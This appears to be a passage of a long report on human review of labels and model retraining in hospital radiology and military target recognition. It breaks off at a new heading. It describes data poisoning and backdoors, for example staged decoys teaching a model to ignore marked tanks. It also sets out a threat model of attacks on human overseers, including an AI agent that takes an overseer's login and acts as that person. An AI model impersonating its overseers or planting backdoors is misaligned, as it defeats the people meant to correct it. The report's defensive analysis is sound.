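Experts can disagree even about images in their own field. Marzahl, Bertram and colleagues (2020), in *Are fast labeling methods reliable?*, asked ten pathology experts to mark dividing cells in images of dog tumours. Counting these cells helps to grade the cancer. Each expert's overlap with the reference labels, scored from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.31 to 0.54. On an easier task, telling apart five types of cell from horses' lungs, the scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.82.

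The health care poisoning review discussed earlier puts disagreement between expert radiologists at about 3–5% of cases. That sounds low, but two people who both call nearly every X-ray normal will agree on most of them whatever their skill. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of images on which two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept their own overall rate of positive answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

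Suppose two radiologists each read the same 1,000 X-rays and disagree on 4% of them.

| | Radiologist B: collapsed lung | Radiologist B: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A: collapsed lung | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Radiologist A: normal | 20 | 950 | 970 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The two radiologists agree on 960 X-rays, so pₒ is 0.96. The chance that both would say "collapsed lung" at random is 0.03 × 0.03, and the chance that both would say "normal" is 0.97 × 0.97, so pₑ is about 0.942. Kappa is then 0.018 / 0.058, or about 0.31. Between them they flagged 50 patients but agreed on only 10 of those. If each had flagged half of the X-rays and they had still disagreed on 4%, kappa would be 0.92.

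Kappa measures agreement, not accuracy. Two radiologists can have a high kappa even if they both overlook faint collapses or both accept the same wrong suggestion from a machine.

### What training adds

Few studies directly compare crowd workers, trained annotators and domain experts on the same images. Volkov and colleagues cite earlier work in which one expert's label was better than the average of ten crowd labels for classes that are hard to tell apart. Majority voting cancels out random errors, but it doesn't help when most annotators share a misconception.

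In their own project, training helped seven annotators who were not experts. Before labelling, the annotators studied a group of related classes together, wrote working definitions and settled doubtful cases with the researchers. They could also consult expert-verified reference photographs. One label had confused a Saharan viper with an American sidewinder, two snakes that look nearly identical to most people. The team corrected it after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

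The researchers had expected to write reliable instructions in advance, but new questions kept arising, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. They had to revise the rules repeatedly and then begin a second pass through images already labelled. For the hospital group, a similar question would be whether a barely visible rim of air counts as a collapsed lung. If radiologists settle it halfway through, someone has to recheck the earlier labels.

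Trained people also made mistakes that software could find. On a set of difficult images where OpenAI's GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators, the annotators accepted or incorporated its answer about half the time. Volkov and colleagues conclude that an AI model alone does better than crowd workers without much training or expertise, and that people working with a model do better than either. They base this on their experience of the project, not on a controlled trial. AI judges are also not reliable enough to work alone. The ones tested in *Hard or Mislabeled?* caught 68% of the wrong labels in a selected set of ImageNet images, and 14% of the labels they rejected were correct.

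A qualification test checks labellers on images with known answers before they start work, and control images mixed into later batches show whether their accuracy has dropped. For rare conditions, these tests need extra positive cases, because a random sample of 100 X-rays would include only about three that show a collapsed lung.

Two people can label each image independently (double reading), with a third settling their disagreements (adjudication). For the 1,000 X-rays above, this would take 2,040 readings instead of 1,000. If each radiologist missed 10% of collapsed lungs and their misses were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. In practice both tend to miss the faint ones, and the adjudicator never sees a case that both called normal.

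*Mitosis domain generalization in histopathology images* (2022) describes a procedure that addresses this weakness. One pathologist marked dividing cells and lookalikes, and a model searched for cells that the pathologist had missed but did not suggest labels for them. A second pathologist then classified all the cells without seeing the first pathologist's labels.

### Do people copy a machine's mistakes?

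Marzahl and colleagues tested this with the same ten experts. About two weeks after marking the tumour images unaided, the experts corrected a set of marks they believed a computer had made. The researchers had made these marks from the reference labels by removing the labels of 149 dividing cells (20% of the total) and adding 149 false ones. The table shows how often the experts accepted the false labels.

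| How hard the false cell was to recognise | Experts marked it without help | Experts left it in place when suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 71% |
| Medium | 17% | 77% |
| Hard | 26% | 84% |

A false suggestion raised the error rate by almost 60 percentage points, even for cells that were easy to recognise. The experts restored only 18–41% of the removed cells, depending on difficulty, although they had marked 26–66% of the same cells when working alone.

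Yet their labels improved overall. The average overlap score rose from 0.43 to 0.70, and the time per image fell from 338 seconds to 111. Some of this improvement was automatic, because four-fifths of the suggested marks came straight from the reference labels. Even so, a model trained on one assisted expert's labels was 90% accurate on average, compared with 87% for models trained on the combined labels of several unassisted experts. The researchers had added false cells and removed real ones in equal numbers, which may have hidden some of the harm.

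Machine suggestions can therefore do more good than harm when they are mostly right and their errors are accidental. But if an attacker controls the labelling model, experts who readily accept its suggestions will approve tampered labels too.

Radiologists show a similar weakness in diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, which built up trust, and then 40 test cases in which 12 suggestions were wrong, so these figures may not match results with a real product.

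Experience gave readers more protection against software errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans. When the software marked an aneurysm (a bulging blood vessel) that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63%. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63%. Each group's figures come from 30 readings, too few to show that very experienced readers are immune.

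The effect also depends on how ambiguous the images are. Penquitt and colleagues compared labels people gave with and without seeing a proposed class. People tended to choose the proposed class for kitchen objects, for example, but it hardly influenced their labels for road users in KITTI. A pedestrian is usually easier to recognise than a faint line on an X-ray, so suggestions may be safer for street scenes than for medical images.

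### Blind labelling and planted mistakes

Warning people about an AI system does not seem to be enough to prevent errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a chest X-ray study in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, found that attempts to influence radiologists' attitudes to AI beforehand made no significant difference to their errors.

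Blind labelling, in which people answer before they see any suggestion, prevents copying but gives up most of the time that suggestions save. To keep more of that saving, the hospital group's radiologists could label a random share of the X-rays blind and correct machine labels on the rest. Comparing the two sets of labels would show how far the suggestions were influencing the radiologists. Penquitt and colleagues used a small set of blind labels to correct the others statistically, which reduced the bias towards the proposed class by up to about half.

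Agreement between labellers is a poor substitute for this comparison. In *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025), 18 volunteers divided videos into events, with and without machine suggestions. The suggestions cut the time by 35% for most volunteers. But the researchers warn that suggestions can lead labellers to adopt the machine's answer, so that agreement rises while the labels become less valid.

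Staff could measure directly how often radiologists copy wrong suggestions by planting them in 100 X-rays with known answers and counting how many the radiologists leave uncorrected. If they left 70, the true copying rate would probably be between 60% and 78%. The staff would have to remove these labels before training the model. None of these experiments tested whether planted mistakes also make people more careful.

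### Effort, pay and attitude

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 online workers checked figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Some workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This group rejected fewer suggestions than the others and accepted more wrong ones. Because the task involved tables, the results may not carry over to images.

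However, they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. Accuracy was about the same in a statistical model that allowed for other differences. Extra effort mainly changed the kind of mistake people made. In a poisoning attack, accepting a wrong label is usually worse than questioning a right one, so rejecting a label should take no more work than accepting it. For example, a reviewer could click "doubtful" and leave the correction to somebody else.

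A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers, on top of £1.95 for the task, made no clear difference. A larger bonus might have worked better. But workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules, so they probably made many of their mistakes because they lacked knowledge that no bonus would supply.

People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. This is an argument for including sceptics in a review team, but not for choosing only sceptics.

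### Supervisors as a target

Anyone with the authority to refuse an update can also let a bad one through, so attackers have a reason to target supervisors. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, set out a threat model, a systematic list of possible attacks. They treat human oversight as if it were a computer system and look for ways into it, such as the overseers' logins and the managers who can give overseers instructions.

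They start from four things overseers need to be effective. The last column of the table shows how the threats they identify apply to the hospital group.

| What overseers need | What an attacker could do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of how the system behaves | Poison the data or alter the model | Radiologists approve a version without knowing that it has a backdoor |
| Power to intervene | Overload the network | Staff cannot withdraw a faulty version |
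| Control over their own actions | Steal a login or make threats | An intruder approves an update from a senior radiologist's account |
| The right motives | Offer a bribe or get an accomplice hired | A labelling contractor marks chosen X-rays as normal |

Ditz and colleagues also consider an AI agent that obtains an overseer's login and acts as that person. Their countermeasures include intrusion detection software, encryption, staged attacks to find weaknesses, and training that covers bribery and threats as well as fraudulent emails. They also recommend secure channels for people to report being pressured.

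The model is theoretical and does not show how often such attacks happen. It covers people who watch a system in use, the kind of overseers EU law requires, and not those who label data or approve training runs, though most of the threats it describes apply to them too. Labelling contractors may be an easier target than senior approvers, because there can be many of them and the hospital may not know who they are. But each contractor sees only part of the data, while one approver can release a whole model.

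### Keeping custody of the data

*AI Data Security* (2025) is the fullest official advice on protecting training data. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA encourages defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to use the NSA guidance.

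Much of the advice concerns provenance records, which show where each image came from and who has changed it. These records should be append-only, so that staff can add entries but not alter or delete old ones. If somebody crops an image or corrects its label, the new version becomes a new entry.

Cryptographic hashes and digital signatures make such a record hard to falsify. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and changing a single pixel changes the code. A signature uses a secret key to show who vouched for a file and that nobody has altered it since. Under the guidance, whoever makes a change signs it. Before each training run, software checks the database's certificate and stops the run if the check fails.

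Hashes are particularly useful for public datasets that consist of web links. Anyone who takes over an expired web address can replace the images behind it, and according to the guidance, poisoning some datasets this way can cost as little as $60. If the dataset's makers published a hash of every image, users could detect and discard the replacements.

But a signature proves only who vouched for an image, not that the image is harmless. The check still succeeds if a partner hospital signs a poisoned scan or an intruder uses a radiologist's key. The guidance notes that changes which look valid to human reviewers are harder to defend against. It also treats gradual change as a sign of drift and abrupt change as a sign of tampering, but a targeted attack may hardly change average performance, so this test could miss it.

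Two older security practices limit what one dishonest or compromised person can do. Separation of duties means that nobody who supplies or labels data can also approve the model trained on it. Two-person approval requires two authorised people to agree to a change before it takes effect. Ditz and colleagues list neither among their countermeasures, but both are in the US government's general catalogue of security controls, to which the NSA guidance refers readers.

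| Control | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | Untraceable changes; after an incident, it shows which other images came from the same source | Harmful images from a source that everyone trusts |
| Hashes and signatures | Secret changes to stored or downloaded files | Images poisoned before anyone signed them; stolen keys |
| Separation of duties | One insider who both plants bad data and approves the result | Insiders who work together; an approver who cannot recognise the bad data |
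| Two-person approval | One bribed, threatened or careless approver; one stolen login | An attack that compromises both accounts; a mistake that both people make |

A second approver adds little if neither person can see the problem. The professional labellers tested earlier caught less than 14% of poisoned images whose labels were correct. Two such people working independently would catch at most about 26%, and fewer if they tended to miss the same images. The second approver may also follow the first, as the pathology experts followed the computer. Each should therefore record a decision before seeing the other's.

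These controls matter most when many outsiders contribute data. Bühler and Schutera (2026) found in *!Imperio, smolVLA* that adding three tampered recordings to 320 clean ones was enough to make a robot arm stop working on command, without changing its ordinary performance. A provenance record would not have shown that those recordings were harmful, but once somebody noticed the fault, investigators could have used the record to trace the contributor and everything else that person had supplied.

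The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) concludes that established security practices could reduce many of the risks to AI data but are not well suited to others. A correctly labelled, properly signed image that still plants a backdoor is probably one of the hardest cases, because every record about it is accurate.

### What would show that experts are worth the cost

Cheaper alternatives to full expert labelling include trained annotators, AI judges, and machine labels with occasional expert checks. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) discusses the last kind, in which experts check a random sample and software uses the results to decide which other machine labels to accept. These methods can mathematically limit the error rate, but only while the checked images are representative of the rest. The paper found signs in its own cell-image data that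 conditions shifted as labelling went on.

A low overall error rate may not be good enough for a rare condition either. Suppose radiologists check 300 random X-rays that a model has labelled normal and find no mistakes. They can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the model's normal labels are wrong. In the earlier example with 93,500 normal labels, the model could still have missed up to 935 collapsed lungs, nearly half of the 2,000 in the pool.

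A fair trial would compare four ways of labelling X-rays whose diagnoses had been confirmed by CT scans. In the first, radiologists would label the images without seeing machine labels. In the second, a different group of radiologists would correct machine labels. In the third, two trained annotators would read each image and an adjudicator would settle disagreements. In the fourth, experts would check a random sample of machine labels. Each method would have the same budget, so the cheaper ones could label more images. Researchers would include wrong machine labels and tampered images without telling the labellers, then train the same kind of model on each set of labels and count the collapsed lungs each model missed.

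Full expert labelling would be worth paying for if it led to fewer missed cases or fewer successful attacks for the same money. If radiologists were better only on faint collapses, the hospital group could send them just the doubtful images and a random sample of the others. Like the retraining experiment proposed earlier, the trial might need up to 1,100 confirmed collapsed lungs, so several hospitals would probably have to pool their scans.

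Approvers need a separate test, because someone who labels well may still be bad at judging a whole update. A hospital could give them the records of 100 past or simulated updates, 20 of them harmful but not marked as such, and count how many of the 20 they refused. The earlier calculation for the hospital group assumed that reviewers catch half of all bad updates. If they caught only a tenth, the wait for approval would be justified only if nearly one update in four were bad, instead of one in 21.

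## Can human-reviewed retraining keep up in war?

An army has less time than a hospital to approve an update, and its opponent chooses much of what the cameras see. New camouflage can make a target recognition model worse within days, and the footage engineers would use to correct it may include scenes the opponent staged. Armies therefore have stronger reasons than hospitals both to retrain quickly and to check their training data.

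### How armies label images and update models

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find military objects in drone and satellite images. The US military now uses the Maven Smart System for targeting decisions, including in the Iran conflict, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*. Bharat Patel, who worked on Maven, told ChinaTalk that much of the early footage contained no relevant targets. The models did poorly in operations, and the team learned that it had to keep collecting relevant images. Similarly, the Army had no recordings from its tanks' thermal sights, so engineers had to build a box to collect them.

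People label Maven's images. Wikipedia's *Project Maven* puts the training set at at least four million images. In September 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over much of Maven, invited bids for a labelling contract worth up to $708 million over up to seven years. NGA (2024) called it the agency's largest labelling effort. The start-up Enabled Intelligence won the contract, Breaking Defense reported. The size of its workforce is not public, but if each labeller cost $100,000 a year, the full amount would pay for about 1,000 people for seven years.

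The US Army's aided target recognition software points out possible targets to soldiers. According to ExecutiveGov, Army engineers adapted it for drone missions with an operational unit in 2026, using the soldiers' feedback, and plan a live flight test in Arizona. They train it on images from many environments so that it can find hidden or camouflaged targets.

Ukraine has far more combat footage. In December 2024, ThePrint reported on a system built in 2022 to show commanders live video from nearby drone crews. Its operators began saving the video only after they realised it could serve as a record of the war. In March 2026, Ukraine gave allied governments and companies access to more than two million hours of drone footage, according to DW. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 1,000 years to watch it all.

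Labelling only a selection of frames takes much less work. Ukraine's Avengers Labs, a platform where approved companies can train models, has about five million frames showing tanks, artillery, infantry and drones. If each frame contained one object, drawing the boxes would take about five person-years at the seven seconds per box estimated earlier. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* reports that a system trained on this data analyses over 100,000 video streams a month and detects about 70% of enemy targets.

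| Programme | Labelled images | New footage | How often the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven | At least 4 million | Not public | "On a regular basis", according to the agency's director in Defense One (2024) |
| US Army target recognition | Not public | Not public | No interval published |
| Ukraine | About 5 million frames in Avengers Labs | More than five terabytes a day across the wider archive | No interval published, though the dataset grows constantly |

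The only published timetable is for approval. By late 2025, the agency that runs Maven had accredited its first two vision models, one of them within Maven, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) describes a 90-day process for companies that want accreditation. If every retrained version had to repeat that process, a company submitting one version at a time could release about four a year. It is unclear whether retraining requires a new accreditation.

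### Decoys, staged scenes and tampering

Camouflage and decoys can fool a model even if its training data is clean. A net can hide a tank by breaking up its outline, and a model can mistake an inflatable tank for a real one with high confidence. Label audits and provenance records cannot prevent this because nobody has tampered with the data. Retraining can help, but only if somebody finds out which tanks were inflatable, which may take another sensor or a second flight.

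Staged scenes do harm once footage of them enters the training data. Suppose an opponent puts the same marking on all its decoys and lets drones film them for a month. Analysts correctly label each one as a decoy, and the retrained model learns to treat the marking as a sign of a decoy. If the marking then appears on real tanks, the model ignores them. The opponent has planted a backdoor without access to any computer, and every label and record is accurate. A reviewer who checks only the labels would approve the update, but an intelligence analyst might reject it after asking why all the decoys look alike.

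Tampering inside the data supply means adding, altering or relabelling images between the camera and the training run. Long supply chains make this easier to hide. Enabled Intelligence, the company with the Maven labelling contract, also offers more than 500,000 hours of labelled video from Ukraine, but according to Kyiv Post it did not disclose where the footage came from. It may have good security reasons, and nothing suggests that the footage is harmful, but a buyer who found a suspicious image might be unable to trace it. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian companies can also collect training data from social media, where anyone can post.

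Separation of duties and provenance records limit tampering by insiders, and AutoDetect can find some large patches. Avengers Labs also checks that companies have no ties to Russia, but that check is meant to prevent data leaks, so it offers little protection against staged scenes already in the collection.

*The Data Is the Target* describes how the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to conclude wrongly that it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system had combined secret intelligence with public data. The article does not attribute the mistake to tampering, and the case did not involve retraining a vision model, but it shows that trained analysts can believe a wrong output when the stakes are high.

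### The case for learning quickly

New equipment is the best reason to retrain fast, because a model cannot reliably identify a vehicle that was missing from its training data. According to CSIS, Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets, and these models run on cheap chips and can be retrained quickly as the battlefield changes. Patel thinks a fast cycle of collecting, training, testing and releasing matters more than realistic exercises, since the next war may not resemble those exercises. He includes testing in that cycle, so he is arguing for faster review, not for skipping it.

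The earlier calculation for the hospital group shows how much the length of a review matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that new camouflage makes the old model miss 12 extra vehicles a day. A bad update would miss 40 extra vehicles a day for five days, or 200 in total, and reviewers catch half of all bad updates. Review therefore prevents an average of 100 misses per bad update. The old model misses three extra vehicles during a six-hour review, so the review is worthwhile if more than about 3% of updates are bad. It misses 168 during a 14-day review, which would not be worthwhile even if every update were bad.

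A drone that has lost its radio link can still recognise targets by itself with a fixed model, so lost communications alone are not a strong argument for onboard learning. Many attack drones fly only once, which leaves them little time to learn. For drones that return, crews can install a tested update between flights. Onboard learning would be more useful to a vessel or ground vehicle that spends weeks out of contact.

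Armies also have too few people to label everything their drones record. Labelling takes "large numbers of individuals", according to Breaking Defense (2024), and analysts who know enemy equipment well have other work in wartime. This shortage is mainly a reason to use machine labelling at a base, where specialists can still check a sample, and it doesn't require a weapon to retrain itself.

### The case against learning in combat

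A weapon's detections in combat rarely get verified labels. Video of a strike may show an explosion without showing whether the burning vehicle was a tank, a decoy or a farm truck. A model that learned from its own detections would be prone to confirmation bias, and a later test would be even less likely to correct a wrong label than in a hospital, because the evidence may be behind enemy lines.

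An opponent can exploit a model that keeps learning during use by showing it misleading scenes. In the experiments on test-time adaptation, safeguards could greatly reduce this danger, but the attackers did not know about the safeguards or adapt to them. In a war, the opponent may capture a drone and study how it learns.

Onboard learning also makes earlier test results less informative, because each drone would soon be running its own untested model, like the aircraft in the earlier example. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that how AI components will perform is unknown in scenarios that testers have not tried. Offline retraining raises the same problem, but testers can examine the new version before anyone uses it.

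Mistakes can kill civilians, and Patel told ChinaTalk that it is very easy to confuse a military vehicle with a civilian one. Suppose a drone films 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military. A model that finds 70% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 14 military vehicles and about ten civilian ones. If an update raised the false-alarm rate to 2%, the model would flag about 20 civilian vehicles, more than the 14 military ones. A release check that measured only how many military vehicles the model found would miss this increase. To catch it, testers would need many images of civilian vehicles, which a collection of military targets may lack.

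A person who checks each target before a strike could prevent some of these deaths. But in the experiments, pathologists and radiologists often accepted a machine's wrong suggestions, and an operator under fire has less time to check them than a radiologist does.

### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It does not mention machine learning, but it requires the military to test any weapon changed after initial operational testing to make sure that its critical safety features still work. The Pentagon's testing director can also order extra tests for each new "operating state" (the system's status). The Congressional Research Service (2026) reads this as covering changes caused by machine learning, which would require the system to be tested again.

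This makes continuous learning in a weapon hard to justify, because each update could require new tests. But the directive does not ban continuous learning or require a person to approve every label or update. It calls for automated testing tools "whenever feasible", so software could do much of a release check.

The directive also requires testers to confirm that a system's autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval enters service, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A model that takes months to update could therefore fail to meet the policy.

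Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment can require a new review by three senior officials. Adding a new class of target might require one, but retraining on a few more pictures of a known tank probably would not. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the directive's separate testing rules. Congress's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* provides for reporting each waiver to the defence committees within 30 days.

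The directive covers weapon systems, including the functions that identify targets and point them out to operators. It excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. A reconnaissance drone's model may therefore fall outside the directive even if an analyst later uses the model's detections to choose a target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon would require a new definition.

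These rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language article that cites the Washington Post, and none appears to have followed since. The same order requires agencies to ensure that AI systems US forces depend on cannot be modified without prior approval, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). On a plain reading, this would stop a supplier from releasing a retrained model on its own authority.

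The Pentagon is short of the staff it needs to follow the policy. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned officials from ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach staff the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February. The ten projects were among more than 300, and some were at an early stage. But without monitoring, nobody can tell when a model needs retraining or whether an update has made it worse.

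### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In a statement on 21 November 2026, it urged governments to prohibit those that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

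The statement, as A News reports it, does not mention weapons that learn after activation. They would be obvious candidates for the ban on unpredictable weapons, because their behaviour could depend on images that testers never saw. A weapon that engineers retrain at a base and then retest is easier to justify, since its model stays fixed during the mission. But a fixed model can still behave unpredictably in untested conditions, so it would not automatically satisfy the ICRC.

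Governments have not agreed to such a ban. At a UN conference that ended on 21 November, they gave a group of experts two years to draft an instrument and left open whether it would be binding. In September, the United States and Russia got requirements that such weapons work "predictably" and "reliably" removed from a draft text, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which cites the Washington Post. The draft also lost a requirement that a person verify targets before a strike. If the predictability and reliability requirements stay out, the ICRC will have less text on which to base a restriction on learning weapons.

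### Faster review, spare models and new thresholds

Armies can respond to a change within hours without letting weapons teach themselves. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Response | Time needed | What it can fix | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining with quick review by specialists | Hours to days | New vehicles and camouflage | Staged scenes that the specialists do not recognise |
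| Switching to another pre-tested model | Minutes | Changes that somebody foresaw, such as snow | A vehicle missing from every model's training data |
| Recalibration | Minutes | Too many false alarms or too many missed targets | A model that cannot tell the objects apart |

Quick review works best when people check only what is new. Four specialists who spent 30 seconds on each image could examine 2,880 in six hours. If planted images made up 0.1% of the data, the specialists would have about a 94% chance of seeing at least one, though they might not recognise it. Meanwhile, software could test the retrained model on a trusted set that includes civilian vehicles. The Army's work with an operational unit suggests that soldiers can help adapt a model, but it has not published how long that took or how much the model improved.

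Spare models suit Ukraine's approach because small models cost little to train and test. A Ukrainian specialist says in CEPA's *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* that developers can use the country's tagged images to train models "for very specific tasks". A unit might carry one model for snow, one for thermal cameras and one for intercepting drones, each with its own test results. A person or software still has to choose the right model. If software chooses, testers have to check its choices too, because an opponent might be able to trigger a switch to the wrong model.

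Recalibrating the alarm threshold can reduce false alarms while engineers prepare a new model. In war, however, an opponent can use decoys to get operators to raise the threshold, and the model may then miss real tanks. Operators could limit this danger by agreeing on a permitted range in advance and by checking why alarms have increased before changing the threshold.

On the available evidence, an army should try a spare model or a new threshold first and save rapid retraining for objects its models cannot recognise. It has little reason to let a weapon retrain itself during an attack, because a fixed model can operate without a radio link and nobody can verify new labels.

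### What armies have not published

Most of the published figures describe how much data armies have, not how well their updates work. Ukraine's 70% detection rate came without a false-alarm rate or an explanation of how officials counted the targets the system missed. None of the programmes described here has published how many updates were harmful, how many harmful updates reviewers stopped, or how often its models mistake civilian vehicles for military ones. There is no publicly confirmed case of an opponent poisoning a military vision model in combat, but an army that discovered one would have good reason to keep it secret.

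Some of this secrecy is justified. If an opponent knew that a model changed every 30 days, it could estimate how long new camouflage would work. Armies could still let independent testers see the figures, or publish them after a delay.

Researchers could use Ukraine's archive to measure how much slow updates hurt a model's performance. They could train a model on footage from before a certain date, test it on the following weeks, and repeat this through the war with daily, monthly and quarterly updates. They would need reliable labels for the test footage, including for decoys and civilian vehicles. The results would show how quickly a fixed model became outdated, but not how Russian forces would have behaved if they had known the model was learning from them.

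## How a supervised retraining and recalibration is carried out

Hospitals usually have weeks to update a model, so the hypothetical hospital group can carry out every check in turn. The table shows one quarterly update of its X-ray model. The roles and limits are invented, and nobody in the table tests or approves their own work.

| Step | Who decides | Evidence | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
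| Trigger | The radiologist in charge of the model | Newly labelled images show more misses or false alarms | A new threshold solves the problem |
| Data intake | Data manager | Record of each image's source, signatures | An unlisted source or a failed signature |
| Choice of images to label | Software, under radiologists' rules | The model's uncertainty, plus a random draw | Too few random images |
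| Labelling and audit | Radiologists who did not supply the images | Two independent readings and a label audit | Suspicious images that nobody can explain |
| Training | Engineers | A log of data, settings and software | An unexplained change in any of them |
| Comparison with the old model | Testers who did not train the new one | Results on the trusted set, overall and by subgroup | One missed limit |
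| Silent trial | Testers and radiologists | Current X-rays on which the two versions disagree | New misses with a common cause |
| Limited release | Two approvers | Everything above | Either approver refuses |
| Monitoring | The radiologist in charge | Alarm rates and random checks | A breached limit |
| Rollback | Any radiologist on duty | A serious error or a breached limit | Nothing, because the old version is always ready |

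### Starting the update and accepting the data

*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) points out that no rule defines when a model needs an update or who should notice. It cites research showing that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices reported an update with new data, so hospitals have few published updates to learn from. The hospital group therefore makes one radiologist responsible for checking a random sample of recent X-rays every month. If sensitivity has fallen by more than five percentage points, the radiologist first tests whether a new threshold would be enough, as it was in the London mammography trial.

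The car industry has published more detailed criteria for data. ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI safety in road vehicles, lists properties a dataset should have, such as completeness, traceability and independence (no leakage between training and test images). *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* turns these into pass-or-fail tests. One example requires at least 10,000 images, all labelled, so a set of 11,000 with only 9,500 labelled fails. Engineers also use their experience to list mistakes a model is likely to make, such as taking shadows for obstacles, and collect images to test for them. The hospital group would do the same with skin folds.

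Software can check that a dataset has 10,000 images but not whether 10,000 is enough. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already converted the acceptable risk into target error rates. In the hospital group, clinicians have to set those targets before the update starts.

### Choosing which images to label

In active learning, software chooses which images to label. It often picks those whose predictions have the highest entropy, which in a yes-or-no task are the images with scores nearest 50%. Other methods pick images unlike those already labelled.

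Gabriel, Zandehshahvar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Active Learning for Lung Disease Severity Classification from Chest X-rays*, tested active learning on 2,319 X-rays of COVID-19 patients. They started with a few labelled images and added 20 at a time. With the entropy method, the model typically needed 15.4% of the training images, or roughly 250, to match the accuracy of a model trained on all of them, about 94%. With the same number of randomly chosen images, it made nearly twice as many errors. The reduction in labelling may be smaller in practice, because the team stopped as soon as the score reached its target, which a fluctuating score can do by luck.

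Other results are less favourable. *nnActive* (2025) found that active learning clearly beat plain random selection on three-dimensional medical scans, but hardly beat random selection that favoured the parts of the scan containing the structures of interest. Active learning also picked regions that probably take longer to outline, so labelling fewer images may not save a proportional amount of time. Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *How Many Labels Are Enough?*, warn that the wrong selection method can even raise costs. They recommend comparing methods in a pilot that uses 15–30% of the labelling budget.

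Random samples are still necessary because images selected by criteria such as entropy do not represent the patient population. In Gabriel and colleagues' experiment, 13.3% of the randomly chosen X-rays were normal, compared with 35.3% of those chosen by entropy. Anyone who used the second group to estimate the share of healthy patients would get more than double the true figure. *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime* (2019) found in simulations that such samples also tend to make a model look better than it is.

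Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) show in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* how to correct the bias with weights. An image that was ten times as likely to be picked counts roughly a tenth as much. This works only if every image had some chance of being picked. They also found that the correction can be useless or harmful when training neural networks, because the bias sometimes helps them learn. The practical answer is to train on the chosen images without weights and measure performance on random ones. The hospital group uses 3,000 of its 5,000 labels for uncertain or unusual X-rays, 1,000 for a random recalibration set and 1,000 for a random addition to the trusted set.

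### Comparing the new model with the old one

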